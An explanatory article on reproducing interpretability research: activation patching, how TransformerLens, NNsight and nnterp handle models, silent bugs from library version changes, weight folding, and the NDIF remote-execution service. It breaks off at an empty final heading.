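# Open-source interpretability tools, model organisms and datasets in reproducible research

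## What it takes to check a claim about a model's internals

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network computes by looking inside it. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers set a goal, such as predicting the next word of a text, and a training procedure adjusts the weights over many examples until the network does well at it. Training doesn't produce an explanation of how the network does this. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compared finding that explanation to turning a compiled program back into source code that a person can read.

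Most interpretability findings claim that particular parts of a model do a particular job. To test such a claim, a second group needs the model, software that can examine its internals, enough computing power, and some idea of what a correct answer would look like. To meet each of these needs, researchers have built and shared open software, catalogues of models' parts, models with a known answer planted in them, and datasets.

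### The transformer and its activations

The usual design for a language model is the transformer. It cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3. Each layer has two parts. Its attention heads fetch information from other tokens, so that the vector for "is" can pick up the fact that "France" came earlier. Its feed-forward network, or MLP, then processes each token's vector separately. Both parts add their output to what was there before, which Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write as

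hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + fₗ

where h is the token's vector after layer l, a is the attention output and f the feed-forward output. This running sum is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, and it holds a few hundred numbers per token in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. After the last layer, an output matrix turns the final token's vector into a score, called a logit, for every word in the vocabulary, and a last step converts the scores into probabilities.

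An activation is any vector the network computes while processing an input. Unlike the weights, which stay fixed once training ends, activations are computed anew for each input. Researchers attach small functions called hooks to points in the model to read or change the activations there as the model runs.

Several methods read a model's activations without changing them. The logit lens applies the model's own output matrix to an activation from a middle layer, which shows what words the model would predict if it stopped there. It can mislead because early layers may not encode information in a form that the output matrix can decode. Rai and colleagues report that in BLOOM, the top word in more than half of the earlier layers is often just the input word. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property from activations, such as whether a sentence is in French. A successful probe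 shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. These directions are called features, and researchers hope that each one stands for something a person can recognise, such as "pet" or "breakfast food". More recently, researchers have trained activation oracles, which are language models that answer plain-language questions about another model's activations.

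Other methods intervene on the model's activations. Steering adds a chosen vector to them to shift the model's behaviour. Activation patching replaces an activation from one run with one from another to see whether the output changes. Patching supplies much of the evidence for circuits. A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that a researcher claims carries out a particular task. The standard example is a circuit that continues repeated text. Suppose the name "Dursley" has appeared once, split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and the text now ends with another "D". One attention head has already recorded that "urs" followed the earlier "D". A second head, in a later layer, finds that record and raises the score of "urs" as the next token.

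### A patching experiment with two capitals

Rai and colleagues explain patching with a pair of prompts that differ in one word. The experiment takes three runs:

1. Run the model on "The capital city of France is" and save its activations. The model predicts "Paris".
2. Run it on "The capital city of Italy is". The model predicts "Rome".
3. Run the Italian prompt again, but at one chosen point, say the output of a single attention head, overwrite the activation with the one saved from the French run. Let the rest of the computation proceed from there.

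The usual score is the logit difference, the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Suppose it is +5 on the French prompt and −5 on the Italian one. If the patched run gives −4.8, that head hardly matters to the choice between the two cities. If it gives +3, the patch has moved the score 8 of the possible 10 points, so the head's output accounts for most of the difference between the two answers. Researchers repeat the patched run for every head, layer and token position of interest to map which ones affect the choice. Rai and colleagues prefer the logit difference to the probability of "Paris" because it cancels out components that push both answers up equally, and because probability can miss components that push the right answer down.

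The direction of the copying determines what the experiment tests. Pasting French activations into the Italian run tests whether they are *sufficient* to bring "Paris" back, while pasting Italian activations into the French run tests whether the originals were *necessary*. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses a toy circuit to show how the two results can differ. If the answer depends on both components A and B, restoring either alone does nothing, but breaking either ruins the answer. If A or B alone is enough, breaking one does nothing, and a researcher who only broke components would conclude that neither matters. Real models have something like this second arrangement. Some contain backup heads that take over when the usual head fails, and in one study the paper cites, the backup restored about 70% of the lost effect.

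The choice of prompts also limits what a patching map can show. Both prompts here are in English, ask for a capital, and have a city as the answer. A component that recognises that the answer should be a capital has much the same activation in both runs, so swapping it has almost no effect and it doesn't appear on the map. Finding it would take a different pair of prompts. For a similar case, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest contrasting "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of", which exposes the components that select which fact to recall.

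Checking a claim also depends on technique. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that results are sensitive to details such as the choice of score and how the prompt is corrupted. Two careful groups could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model's internals. For example, one older method corrupts the prompt by adding random noise, but if the noise is slightly weaker than in the original experiments, the model can still recover the right answer.

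### Same code, new test, right answer

Suppose one group claims that a certain attention head carries the identity of the country. A second group can rerun the original code on the original data (reproduction) or test the same claim with a new implementation, dataset or model (replication). It can also ask whether the explanation was right, which neither reproduction nor replication settles.

Researchers use "reproducibility" and "replicability" inconsistently. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) roughly defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data and code, and replicability as getting them from a new study with its own data. But Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar (2024), in *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?*, found that some authors swap the two terms and others make no distinction.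 A report that somebody "reproduced" a finding may therefore refer to either one.

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 30 pieces of interpretability research could be reproduced, using an AI agent to run the code and human experts to check the same items. More than 90% had at least one failure in reproducibility. That figure needs some care, because AI agents had produced 20 of the 30 projects, and a project failed an item if any one of three automated runs failed it. One human-written repository, for a method of erasing concepts from models, lacked the code for the probes and adversarial attacks whose results the paper reported. Another contained a notebook file so malformed that it would not open. An AI-written study of how a model completes acronyms reported a correlation of 0.66, but the rerun gave 0.72 because the original code had silently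 used only the first 20 examples. These are ordinary faults, but people take a long time to find them. The human experts spent an average of 2.2 hours per project, and often more than three on the human-written ones.

Rerunning a paper's code repeats any mistakes in it. Replication is a harder test because it is done without the original code and sometimes without the original model. In *Mechanist* (2026), AI systems were given the central claim from each of 16 recent papers, but not the paper or its repository, and had to design and run their own experiments. Human and AI judges then scored how sound those experiments were, for example whether training and test data stayed separate. The Mechanist system scored higher than two other AI systems, but the scores measure the quality of the experiments, not how many of the 16 claims are true.

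Replicating in a different model raises a more basic difficulty, which is what would count as finding the same thing. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so nobody should expect head 3 in one model to match head 3 in another. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five respects in which two mechanisms might correspond: what they do, where they sit, when in training they appear, how they connect to other parts, and what region of the space of weights they occupy. Trott then tried two of these on heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, in four small models from the openly released Pythia family, with nine versions of each that started from different random seeds. Timing agreed closely. The heads tended to emerge at around 1,000 training steps, after roughly two billion tokens of text. Position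 varied a good deal more. The same claim could thus replicate by one standard and fail by another, and a paper that names a circuit without naming the standard leaves the next group guessing. (Trott measured only where the heads attend, and points out that this does not yet establish what they are for.)

A reproducible result can still be wrong, because a method with a built-in bias will give the same wrong answer in every laboratory that uses it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. Researchers often interpret a direction in activation space by collecting the texts that activate it most strongly and looking for a common theme. When researchers did this with BERT, an earlier language model, they reached dramatically different meanings for the same direction depending on which dataset the texts came from. Repeating the exercise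 on a single dataset might not have revealed the problem. Plausible themes also turn up for directions picked arbitrarily.

Most work in machine learning can be checked against known answers. A spam filter's output, for example, can be compared with messages that people have already sorted. There are no known answers for the inner workings of an ordinary trained model, because training rewards only the output, and many different internal procedures can produce the same output. Human intuition is a poor substitute. When researchers trained a small transformer on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, it learned a method based on Fourier transforms that they understood only in retrospect.

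That leaves indirect testing. A correct explanation should predict what the model does on new inputs, or what breaks when a given part is removed. A failed prediction can refute a claim, provided there is a control to compare the result with. In one AI-written study that Bai and colleagues examined, removing the supposed circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components. A successful prediction is less decisive, because a rival explanation may predict the same thing. Sharkey and colleagues complain that the field has too often treated hypotheses as conclusions, which is understandable given how much work it takes to rule out rival explanations.

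### What keeps outsiders from checking

The most obvious obstacle for a group that knows what it wants to test is that companies keep the weights of many leading models private. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that OpenAI has not disclosed even the architectures of GPT-4 and GPT-5. Every method described above except plain prompting is white-box, meaning that it uses the model's internals. Without the weights, outsiders have only black-box methods, which work from inputs and outputs. Researchers can avoid this problem by using models with openly released weights, unless their work depends on one particular closed model. Services that run an outsider's experiment on a host's machines can in principle extend access further.

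Checking a claim can also take too much compute. Desai and colleagues observe that retraining a large model to check a result is often infeasible. An exact patching sweep needs a fresh run of the model for every component tested, which becomes impractical when the components are the features of a sparse autoencoder. One group can publish the dictionary from an autoencoder it has trained, or copies of a model saved throughout its training, so that others don't have to repeat the training.

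Because interpreting a feature relies on human judgement, researchers also need models for which the correct answer, called the ground truth, is already known. For small networks, they can write a simple program and convert it directly into weights, so that they know the exact algorithm inside. For full language models, they train model organisms, named by analogy with biologists' fruit flies and mice. These are models trained to show a known behaviour, or quirk, so that others can test whether a method finds it. Researchers implant the quirk by further training, known as fine-tuning, using either conversations that demonstrate it (transcript distillation) or invented documents that describe it or take it for granted (synthetic document fine-tuning). An investigator may then be able to compare the model's internals before and after fine-tuning, which is called model diffing. Shared datasets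 and benchmarks also help test methods by fixing the questions and the scoring before anyone sees the results.

The last obstacle was software. Researchers could already attach hooks to a small model from an ordinary notebook, but this stopped working once a model was too large for one machine. In December 2021, *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues) described an internal tool that the AI developer Anthropic used to solve this problem. The tool, also called Garcon, kept the model running on a server and listed named points inside it. A researcher could send a function to any of these points to save or replace the activation there, and the server kept track of which machine held which part of the model. The tool took about 1,000 lines of code, and Anthropic's team used it for essentially all of their interpretability work. Outsiders could read the description but not use the tool, which relied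 heavily on the company's own infrastructure.

Neel Nanda, the second author of that description, later left Anthropic to try independent research and became "extremely frustrated by the state of open source tooling". There was good free software for training and using models, but very little for studying their internals. Nanda responded by creating TransformerLens, a public library for reading and changing activations. Its core features were inspired by Garcon, according to its documentation. In May 2025 Anthropic also released an open-source library for tracing circuits, built by two of its research fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski. These public tools run on models whose weights anyone can download, whereas Garcon ran on Anthropic's own models.

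## Software that reads and changes activations

PyTorch, the framework in which most open language models run, lets a researcher attach a hook to any module (a named part of the network, such as a layer). Early interpretability researchers wrote these hooks by hand, as Dumas recounts in *nnterp* (2025). The code has to use each model's own names for its parts, unpack values in whatever form they arrive, and remove each hook afterwards so that it doesn't alter the next run. Interpretability libraries handle these tasks, but some of the choices built into them change the numbers a researcher gets from the same model.

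### From loading a model to rerunning it

To run the patching experiment on the capitals of France and Italy with TransformerLens, a researcher first loads a model by name. The library fetches the weights from Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly released models and maintains *transformers*, the standard software for running them. The smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a common choice because it runs on a laptop. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and its residual stream holds 768 numbers per token.

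The library gives each internal point an address. For example, `blocks.5.attn.hook_z` refers to what the attention heads in block 5 (the sixth layer, since counting starts at zero) have gathered from other tokens. The activation there is an array with four indices: the prompt, the token, the head, and the position within that head's 64 numbers.

A function called `run_with_cache` runs the French prompt and returns the logits together with the stored activations, which the researcher can look up by address. Storing everything takes a lot of memory, so the function also accepts a filter that keeps only some addresses. To intervene, the researcher writes a short function that receives an activation and returns a changed version. Another function, `run_with_hooks`, attaches it for one run and then removes it. In the notation of TransformerLens 2, the whole experiment for head 3 of block 5 is:

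```python
model = HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("gpt2")
_, saved = model.run_with_cache("The capital city of France is")
point = "blocks.5.attn.hook_z"

def paste(z, hook):
    z[:, :, 3, :] = saved[point][:, :, 3, :]
    return z

patched = model.run_with_hooks(
    "The capital city of Italy is",
    fwd_hooks=[(point, paste)],
)
```

The researcher then compares the logits of "Paris" and "Rome" in `patched` with those from an ordinary run. A loop of a few lines repeats this for all 144 heads. The same two functions also work for other interventions. An example in TransformerLens' *The Hook System* sets a head's output to zero to see what the model does without it.

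### Rebuilding the model or wrapping it

Versions 1 and 2 of TransformerLens copied a model's downloaded weights into their own implementation of a transformer, which was general enough to cover many models, instead of running the model's original code. Researchers could attach a hook to almost any step of the calculation and refer to that step by the same name in every model. They could therefore move an experiment from GPT-2 to LLaMA, a family of open models from Meta, by changing little more than the model's name.

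The drawback was that somebody had to fit each new architecture into the shared implementation by hand. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, calls this the biggest pain point of the first two versions. At its release, version 2.0 supported roughly two dozen model families, and requests for others kept accumulating.

Translation errors could also leave researchers studying a slightly different model from the one its developers had released. According to TransformerLens' *Releases*, version 2.9 brought a number of models "closer to how they behave in Transformers". Version 2.15.1 corrected the way TransformerLens encoded token positions in LLaMA models. TransformerLens also altered a copy of GPT-2 that a researcher had fine-tuned to work without layer normalisation, a rescaling step. The copy kept this step switched off by using an unusual value for a small constant, which TransformerLens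 overwrote. Anyone who loaded the model without correcting this would have been studying a network with some of its normalisation restored. A commenter on *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour* posted code to switch the step off again.

NNsight leaves the model's original code in place. The researcher opens a "trace" and, inside it, writes ordinary Python that refers to the model's internal values as though they had already been computed. NNsight then runs the model and carries out each instruction when the computation reaches the relevant part. In an example from NNsight, the trace sets the output of GPT-2's first layer to zero, saves the output of the seventh, and keeps the final logits. The prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", has 10 tokens, so the saved activation is a 1 × 10 × 768 array. The library works with any PyTorch model and can also send a trace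 to a model on a remote machine.

Tools that keep a model's original code also keep its module names, which differ between architectures. GPT-2's layers sit under `transformer.h` and LLaMA's under `model.layers`, so code written for one fails on the other. Dumas built nnterp on top of NNsight to fix this. It uses a table to translate each architecture's names into a common set, so `layers_output[5]` refers to the output of layer 5 in either model. nnterp covers more than 50 model variants. Another library, pyvene, takes a declarative approach, in which the researcher specifies the interventions and the library implements them.

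TransformerLens 3.0, released on 17 April 2026, also switched to wrapping models, with a new loader, TransformerBridge, that runs Hugging Face's own code. An adapter for each architecture maps the model's parts onto standard ones, such as attention and MLP, and places hooks on them. Contributors now write an adapter instead of reimplementing the model. The release covered 48 architectures and about 9,000 models.

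That figure counts the models the library can load, and nobody has tested all of them in full. The project publishes a table of the ones it has verified. Very large models are especially hard to verify because few contributors have the hardware to run them. Commit messages in the project's repository, TransformerLens' *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*, describe a typical case. A new adapter for MiniMax-M2 matched the original code exactly on a tiny version of the model with random weights. The project listed the full versions, each with more than 100 billion parameters, as still needing verification.

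Translation errors can also occur with wrapping, because the library has to reconstruct any intermediate value that researchers want but the original code doesn't expose. The same commit messages describe a fault in one reconstruction. Many models encode a token's position by rotating parts of its vectors, and a setting determines which numbers the model rotates together. The bridge read this setting but never applied it, so on some models the reconstructed attention differed from the original by around 0.005. Contributors found the fault while adding a new model, and the correction also fixed the tests for DeepSeek-V3, which the library already supported.

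A shared name can also refer to different quantities in different models. In most models, the address `hook_attn_in` gives the residual stream just before attention and its normalisation. OLMo 2 and BERT-style models normalise after each sublayer instead of before it. According to TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode*, the same address in those models gives the residual stream after attention. A researcher who replicates a result across both kinds of model could compare two different quantities without seeing an error message.

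### Folding the normalisation into the next layer

TransformerLens 1 and 2 also rewrote a model's weights when loading it, for reasons related to normalisation. Most transformers rescale each token's residual stream vector to a standard size before passing it to attention or the MLP. RMS normalisation, which LLaMA uses, divides the vector by its root mean square and then multiplies each entry by a learned scale. Layer normalisation, which GPT-2 uses, also subtracts the vector's mean at the start and adds a learned bias at the end.

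Let x be the vector after the division (and after the subtraction of the mean, if there is one). Let g be the learned scale and b the learned bias. The next layer has weights W and a bias of its own, c, so it computes

W(g\*x + b) + c = (W diag(g))x + (Wb + c)

Here \* multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and diag(g) is a matrix with g along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The equation holds because multiplying x by g entry by entry is the same as multiplying it by diag(g). The bias b contributes Wb whatever the input is. The library can therefore store W diag(g) as the new weights and Wb + c as the new bias, and remove g and b from the normalisation step. This change, which researchers call folding, leaves the layer's output the same for every input in exact arithmetic.

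Folding can't absorb the division by the root mean square. Doubling a vector also doubles its root mean square, so the normalised result doesn't change, whereas multiplying by a fixed matrix would give a doubled result.

This is useful for direct logit attribution, a method that splits a word's logit into contributions from different parts of the model. Once the divisor is known, the logit is a sum of one term per part, because the residual stream is a running sum and every step after the division is linear.

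Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers. One head writes (1, 0) to it and another writes (0, 2), so it holds (1, 2). Its root mean square is √((1² + 2²)/2), or about 1.58, and dividing by that gives (0.63, 1.26). Let the scale g be (2, 0.5), and let the readout, which is the output matrix's weights for "Paris", be (1, 1).

| | Head that wrote (1, 0) | Head that wrote (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|
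| After the division | 0.63 | 1.26 |
| True contribution to "Paris", with g | 0.63 × 2 = 1.26 | 1.26 × 0.5 = 0.63 |
| Contribution if a script ignores g | 0.63 | 1.26 |

The head that wrote (1, 0) contributes twice as much as the other one, but a script that ignores g gives the reverse. After folding, the readout becomes (2, 0.5), and a script can multiply it by the normalised vector to get the right answer without handling g separately. According to TransformerLens' *further comments*, it never makes sense to treat the scale and the next layer's weights as separate objects, so the old loader combined them by default.

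The new loader in version 3.0 keeps Hugging Face's weights as they are instead of folding them, which the TransformerLens migration guide describes as the release's biggest change in behaviour. Old scripts that still use the old loading class, HookedTransformer, get folded weights as before. But if a researcher follows the guide's advice and switches to the new loader, a script that multiplies normalised activations by the readout will use (1, 1) instead of (2, 0.5), and the two heads swap places. The change is easy to miss because the script runs without an error and the model, which still applies g in its own normalisation step, makes the same predictions. The documentation on compatibility mode warns that raw weights give "different (wrong) attributions" for this kind of analysis.

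As a safeguard, researchers can add up the contributions and compare the total with the model's actual logit. (Both versions in the example above add up to about 1.9, but only by coincidence.) They can also call `enable_compatibility_mode()` after loading to restore the old processing. The logit lens is safe with either loader if the script passes each activation through the model's own final normalisation layer before applying the output matrix, because that layer applies whatever scale it still holds.

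As well as changing the scale, compatibility mode centres the output matrix, which subtracts the same amount from every word's logit. For example, logits of 5, 3 and 1 become 2, 0 and −2. Probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so the prediction doesn't change, and neither does the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome". But the raw logit of "Paris" does change, so a paper that reported it would now have a different number.

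The old processing also removes the mean from everything the model's parts write to the residual stream. This is harmless in GPT-2, where layer normalisation subtracts the mean anyway, but it changes the vectors' length, which some papers measure. RMS normalisation doesn't subtract the mean, so the mean can matter in models that use it. For these models, TransformerLens' function reference, *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, recommends folding only the scale, without folding biases or centring.

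The library also moves the constants that a layer's attention heads add to their outputs into a single bias for that layer. Each head's constant is the same for every input because the head's attention weights always sum to 1. The layer's output does not change, but an individual head's contribution no longer includes its constant.

These rewrites are mathematically equivalent, but computers round their results, and small differences can grow. Mixture-of-experts models, such as Mixtral, send each token to only a few of their many subnetworks. If rounding changes which subnetworks are chosen, the output can change noticeably. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports a test of Mixtral at 16-bit precision in which the logits' errors, relative to the original model, had a standard deviation of about 0.002. It suggests skipping the processing or using higher precision.

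Even a correct attribution doesn't predict what happens when a researcher removes part of the model, because the removal changes the divisor. Removing the head that wrote (0, 2) lowers the root mean square from 1.58 to 0.71, which raises the other head's contribution from 1.26 to 2.83. The logit of "Paris" therefore rises by more than 0.9, even though the removed head had been adding 0.63 to it. According to the TransformerLens documentation, researchers can usually treat the divisor as a constant, but should think about it when the circuit they are studying makes up a good fraction of the vector's length. Each head makes up a good fraction of the length in this two-number example.

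### The layers that stopped returning tuples

Changes to Hugging Face's code can affect the libraries that wrap it. The best-documented case is version 4.54.0 of *transformers*, which came out on 25 July 2025, according to Hugging Face's *release notes* (2025).

Before version 4.54, a layer in a LLaMA or Qwen model returned a tuple (a fixed sequence of items in Python). The first item was the tensor (the array of activations), so researchers' code took item 0. From version 4.54, the layer returned the tensor by itself. Python also allows code to take item 0 of a tensor, but this gives only the part of the array that belongs to the first prompt.

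Suppose a researcher steers a model on a batch of eight prompts, using code that adds a vector to item 0 of a layer's output. In the older version, item 0 is the whole tensor, so all eight prompts get the vector, but in the newer version only the first prompt does. The program finishes normally, and the researcher sees an average effect roughly an eighth as large and may conclude that steering barely works. Testing the code on a single prompt wouldn't reveal the problem, because both versions do the same thing with one prompt.

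Dumas writes that the change "caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments", without giving a count. The announcement, Hugging Face's *pypi transformers 4.54.0*, gave little warning. It lists six breaking changes, none of which concerns what a layer returns. A separate passage describes simplifying the code that handles optional outputs such as hidden states while keeping its functionality. People who only wanted the model's final output had no reason to notice the change.

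nnterp caught the change on the first day because it tests every model when it loads it. It checks that each layer's output has the expected shape, with one index each for the prompt, the token and the position in the vector. It also checks that interventions alter the model's output and that skipping layers doesn't break the order of the computation. If the researcher has asked for attention probabilities, nnterp checks that they sum to 1 for each token and that changing them affects the result. Its `layers_output` function returns the tensor whether or not the model wraps it in a tuple, so code written with it doesn't depend on the version. The problem hasn't gone away for people who use NNsight directly. As of version 0.8.4, from November 2026, a GPT-2 layer gives a plain tensor but its attention module still gives a tuple.

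Dumas describes these tests as sanity checks, not proof that the library is correct. A shape test can't show whether nnterp has found the right part of the model, because a layer's input, attention output and final output all have the same shape. Changing any of them would also alter the model's output, so a mislabelled part could pass both tests. nnterp's *Model Validation & Testing* lists further limits. A model might transform its attention probabilities after nnterp reads them, so the researcher would see values that differ from the ones the model uses. Renaming a model's parts might cause odd behaviour in rare cases. Some tests don't run if the researcher delays loading the weights. nnterp also warns users if it hasn't been tested with their versions of NNsight or *transformers*, and suggests that they run the tests themselves.

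Hugging Face now updates its Transformers library more often. With version 5.0.0 in January 2026, it planned to move from a minor release every five weeks to one every week (Hugging Face, *pypi transformers 5.0.0*). The library had reached version 5.22 by 29 October, according to Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026), so the actual pace was closer to one every twelve or thirteen days. Some of these changes at least break code visibly. Hugging Face warns in *Release v5.6.0* that any code referring to a certain internal function of the attention modules will stop working until its owner updates it.

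TransformerLens 2 was better protected from this kind of change because it ran its own version of each model and took little more than the weights from Hugging Face. Researchers who wrap the original code get a more faithful copy of the model, but they have to track which version of the code they wrapped.

### Who keeps the libraries working

Very few people maintain these tools. Neel Nanda has not been involved in running TransformerLens for some time. Bryce Meyer, a software engineer, took over. In announcing *TransformerLens 2.0*, Meyer committed the project to semantic versioning, in which a change to the first number of the version warns users that old code may break. The same release moved the library's sparse autoencoder code to a separate project, SAELens. Meyer designed most of the new system for version 3.0 but had to step back before it was ready. Jonah Larson, a former colleague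 who had started contributing in autumn 2025, became the primary maintainer in February 2026 and finished the release.

Work on TransformerLens cost little, but its continuation depended on a few donors. In 2025 Meyer asked for $10,000 on Manifund, a website where donors support individual projects, to work on the new system for two months, plus $3,000 for a junior contributor. With $30,000 in total, Meyer could have managed the library for the rest of the year. Nanda funded the first two months, and disclosed having created the library and having projects that would benefit. Another commenter counted more than 500 public code repositories that depended on TransformerLens, including some from Meta and from the AI safety organisations Redwood Research and Apollo Research. Meyer later reported having enough money for full-time development until the end of the year. nnterp also began as one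 researcher's project, but its code is now hosted alongside the NNsight team's.

AI systems have started to do some of the routine work. Larson announced a tool that would use Anthropic's model Claude to draft adapters for new architectures. The repository's commit messages list Claude Fable 5 as co-author of a batch of more than ten adapters, including the one that exposed the rotation fault. This should help the library keep up with new models. But contributors can now add adapters faster than anyone can read them closely, so the tests that compare each adapter with the original code matter more.

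Maintainers also retire old features, which can break scripts that depend on them. TransformerLens 3.0 dropped several loading options, including one added in version 2.5 that loaded only a model's first few layers. It also launched without the old options for spreading a model over several processors, though contributors built a replacement later in 2026. The old HookedTransformer class still works throughout version 3, but the maintainers intend to remove it in the next major version, along with short model names such as "llama-7b-hf". They may also remove the old hook names.

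The documentation is inconsistent about the old hook names. According to the migration guide, they work on the new loader without changes, but according to the page on compatibility mode, they only work once that mode is switched on. Switching it on to get the names back also applies the old weight processing, unless the user passes an option to turn the processing off. The mode rewrites the weights, and the only way to restore them is to reload the model. The documentation also warns against switching the mode on twice, which is easy to do by accident in a notebook, where people often rerun code.

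### What a paper needs to record

A statement such as "we used TransformerLens on GPT-2" leaves out most of what a second group needs. To rerun the code and get the same numbers, they need to know:

- **The exact model.** This means its full Hugging Face name and the revision of the files, since a short alias may stop working and the owner of a model can update it.
- **The version of every library**, including *transformers* and PyTorch as well as the interpretability tool. A lock file, which lists every installed package with its version number, does this automatically. "Version 4 or later" would cover both sides of the tuple change.
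- **How the code loaded the weights.** For TransformerLens this means the loading class and whether the script used folding, centring or compatibility mode.
- **Where each hook sat**, described in words as well as by address. "The residual stream before attention in layer 5" still makes sense after the address has changed, and it tells people who use another library what to look for.
- **The numerical precision and the attention implementation.** nnterp, for example, has to switch to a slower implementation to read attention probabilities, so those runs don't use quite the same code as ordinary ones.

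Publishing a few reference values also helps: the logits for one or two prompts, the shape of a stored activation and some of its numbers, and one attribution score. The second group can compare these with their own before they spend time on the full experiment. Each value catches a different fault. Matching logits would show that they have the right model, but only the attribution score would reveal a missing scale factor. The prompts should be run in a batch of at least two, because the tuple fault doesn't show up with a single prompt.

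## Experiments on very large and closed models

To reproduce an experiment, a second group needs hardware that can run the model as well as a complete record of the software. At 16-bit precision each parameter takes two bytes, so a model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of memory on graphics processors (GPUs). The group therefore has to split the model across several machines and make the experiment's code work with the split.

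Most researchers have stayed with models that are easier to run. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus et al., 2024) surveyed 184 interpretability papers and noted the largest open model in each. Of the papers since February 2023, 60.6% used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%. Much better open models had come out by then, so a lack of capable models can't fully explain this. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suspect that engineering and infrastructure problems also contribute.

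### Sending the experiment to the model

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a project led from Northeastern University with money from the US National Science Foundation, keeps large models loaded on shared GPUs. Researchers write experiments with NNsight, the tracing library described earlier, and send them to NDIF instead of downloading the models.

In one example, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues set three neurons in Llama-3.1-8B to a high value. This inverts the meaning of the model's output, so that it produces "lie", for instance, where it would have produced "truth". In the paper's design, a remote run of this experiment goes as follows:

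1. NNsight downloads an outline of the model from Hugging Face, without the weights. The researcher writes the change to the neurons inside a trace and adds the option `remote=True`.
2. NNsight records the operations instead of carrying them out. This record is the intervention graph. Each operation is a node, and links join the nodes to the model's own computation. A "getter" link brings a value out of the model into the experiment, and a "setter" link carries a changed value back.
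3. NNsight converts the graph to text and sends it to NDIF. A very large model sits in slices, called shards, on different GPUs. The first shard receives the graph and forwards a full copy to all the others.
4. The server runs the model and carries out the researcher's operations wherever the graph joins it.
5. The first shard collects the values that the researcher marked with `.save()`, and the researcher's computer downloads them.

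The combined graph can't contain a loop. A researcher can copy a value from layer 10 into layer 20, but not from layer 20 back into layer 10 in the same run, because layer 20's value depends on layer 10's.

Returning only the saved values greatly reduces data transfer, because activations are large. Llama-3.1-405B has 126 layers and a residual stream of 16,384 numbers per token. For a 1,000-token prompt, the residual stream after every layer contains about two billion numbers in total, or 4 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. A patching experiment may need only one logit difference, which the server can calculate before sending the result.

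The graph also lets people share a model safely. Anthropic's Garcon ran whatever code a researcher sent, so each user needed a separate copy of the model. NDIF's server combines each user's graph with the model for one run, without changing the model for other users.

By version 0.6.2, according to its documentation, NNsight captured the researcher's code and ran it in a separate thread, which paused at each internal value until the model had computed it. Researchers now work with real arrays instead of placeholders, but they must request values in the order the model computes them. A shared server that runs users' code directly also needs protection other than the graph. The newest release, 0.8.4 (23 November 2026), still uses `remote=True` to send a trace to NDIF.

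The change also affects what researchers keep as a record of an experiment. The 2024 paper described a graph that they could store and rerun, but with the newer design they store code, whose meaning can depend on the version. For instance, the examples for version 0.6.2 take item 0 of a GPT-2 layer's output, which would cause the tuple fault again in 0.8.4.

### What the shared service offers

NDIF runs on H200 and A40 GPU nodes on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, according to its page *The Fabric*. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* features models including Llama-3.1-405B, the much smaller gpt-oss-20B and GPT-J, and the image generator FLUX.1-Schnell. Researchers can also have other models loaded on demand, including checkpoints from partway through training. NDIF's *Get Started* also lists several DeepSeek-R1 models and offers a free access key. It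 describes all the models as open for public use, but according to *The Fabric*, the publicly funded computing is limited to people with a US affiliation or collaborator.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed activation patching on a batch of 32 prompts, using OPT models from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. On their own computing node, loading time grew almost in proportion to model size. On NDIF, it was negligible because the server had already loaded the model. Communication with the server added a roughly constant delay, so NDIF was faster for models with 3 billion parameters or more.

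In a comparison with Petals, which spreads a model over computers contributed by its users, NDIF was about as fast at ordinary remote runs. It was much faster at patching, because a Petals user has to download the activations, change them and send them back.

In the *eDIF* pilot, Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2025) installed NDIF's software on eight GPUs at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany and opened it to 16 researchers from seven European countries for about six weeks. The features participants used most included activation patching and the logit lens. Requests rose to more than 700 in one day. The server handled most of them, but models sometimes froze, and users complained of long waits to download activations. One 70-billion-parameter model occupied five of the eight GPUs, and other models couldn't use the spare memory on those five. A small shared server can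 therefore offer only a few models, and a replication may have to wait until the right one is loaded.

### Reading activations from a busy inference engine

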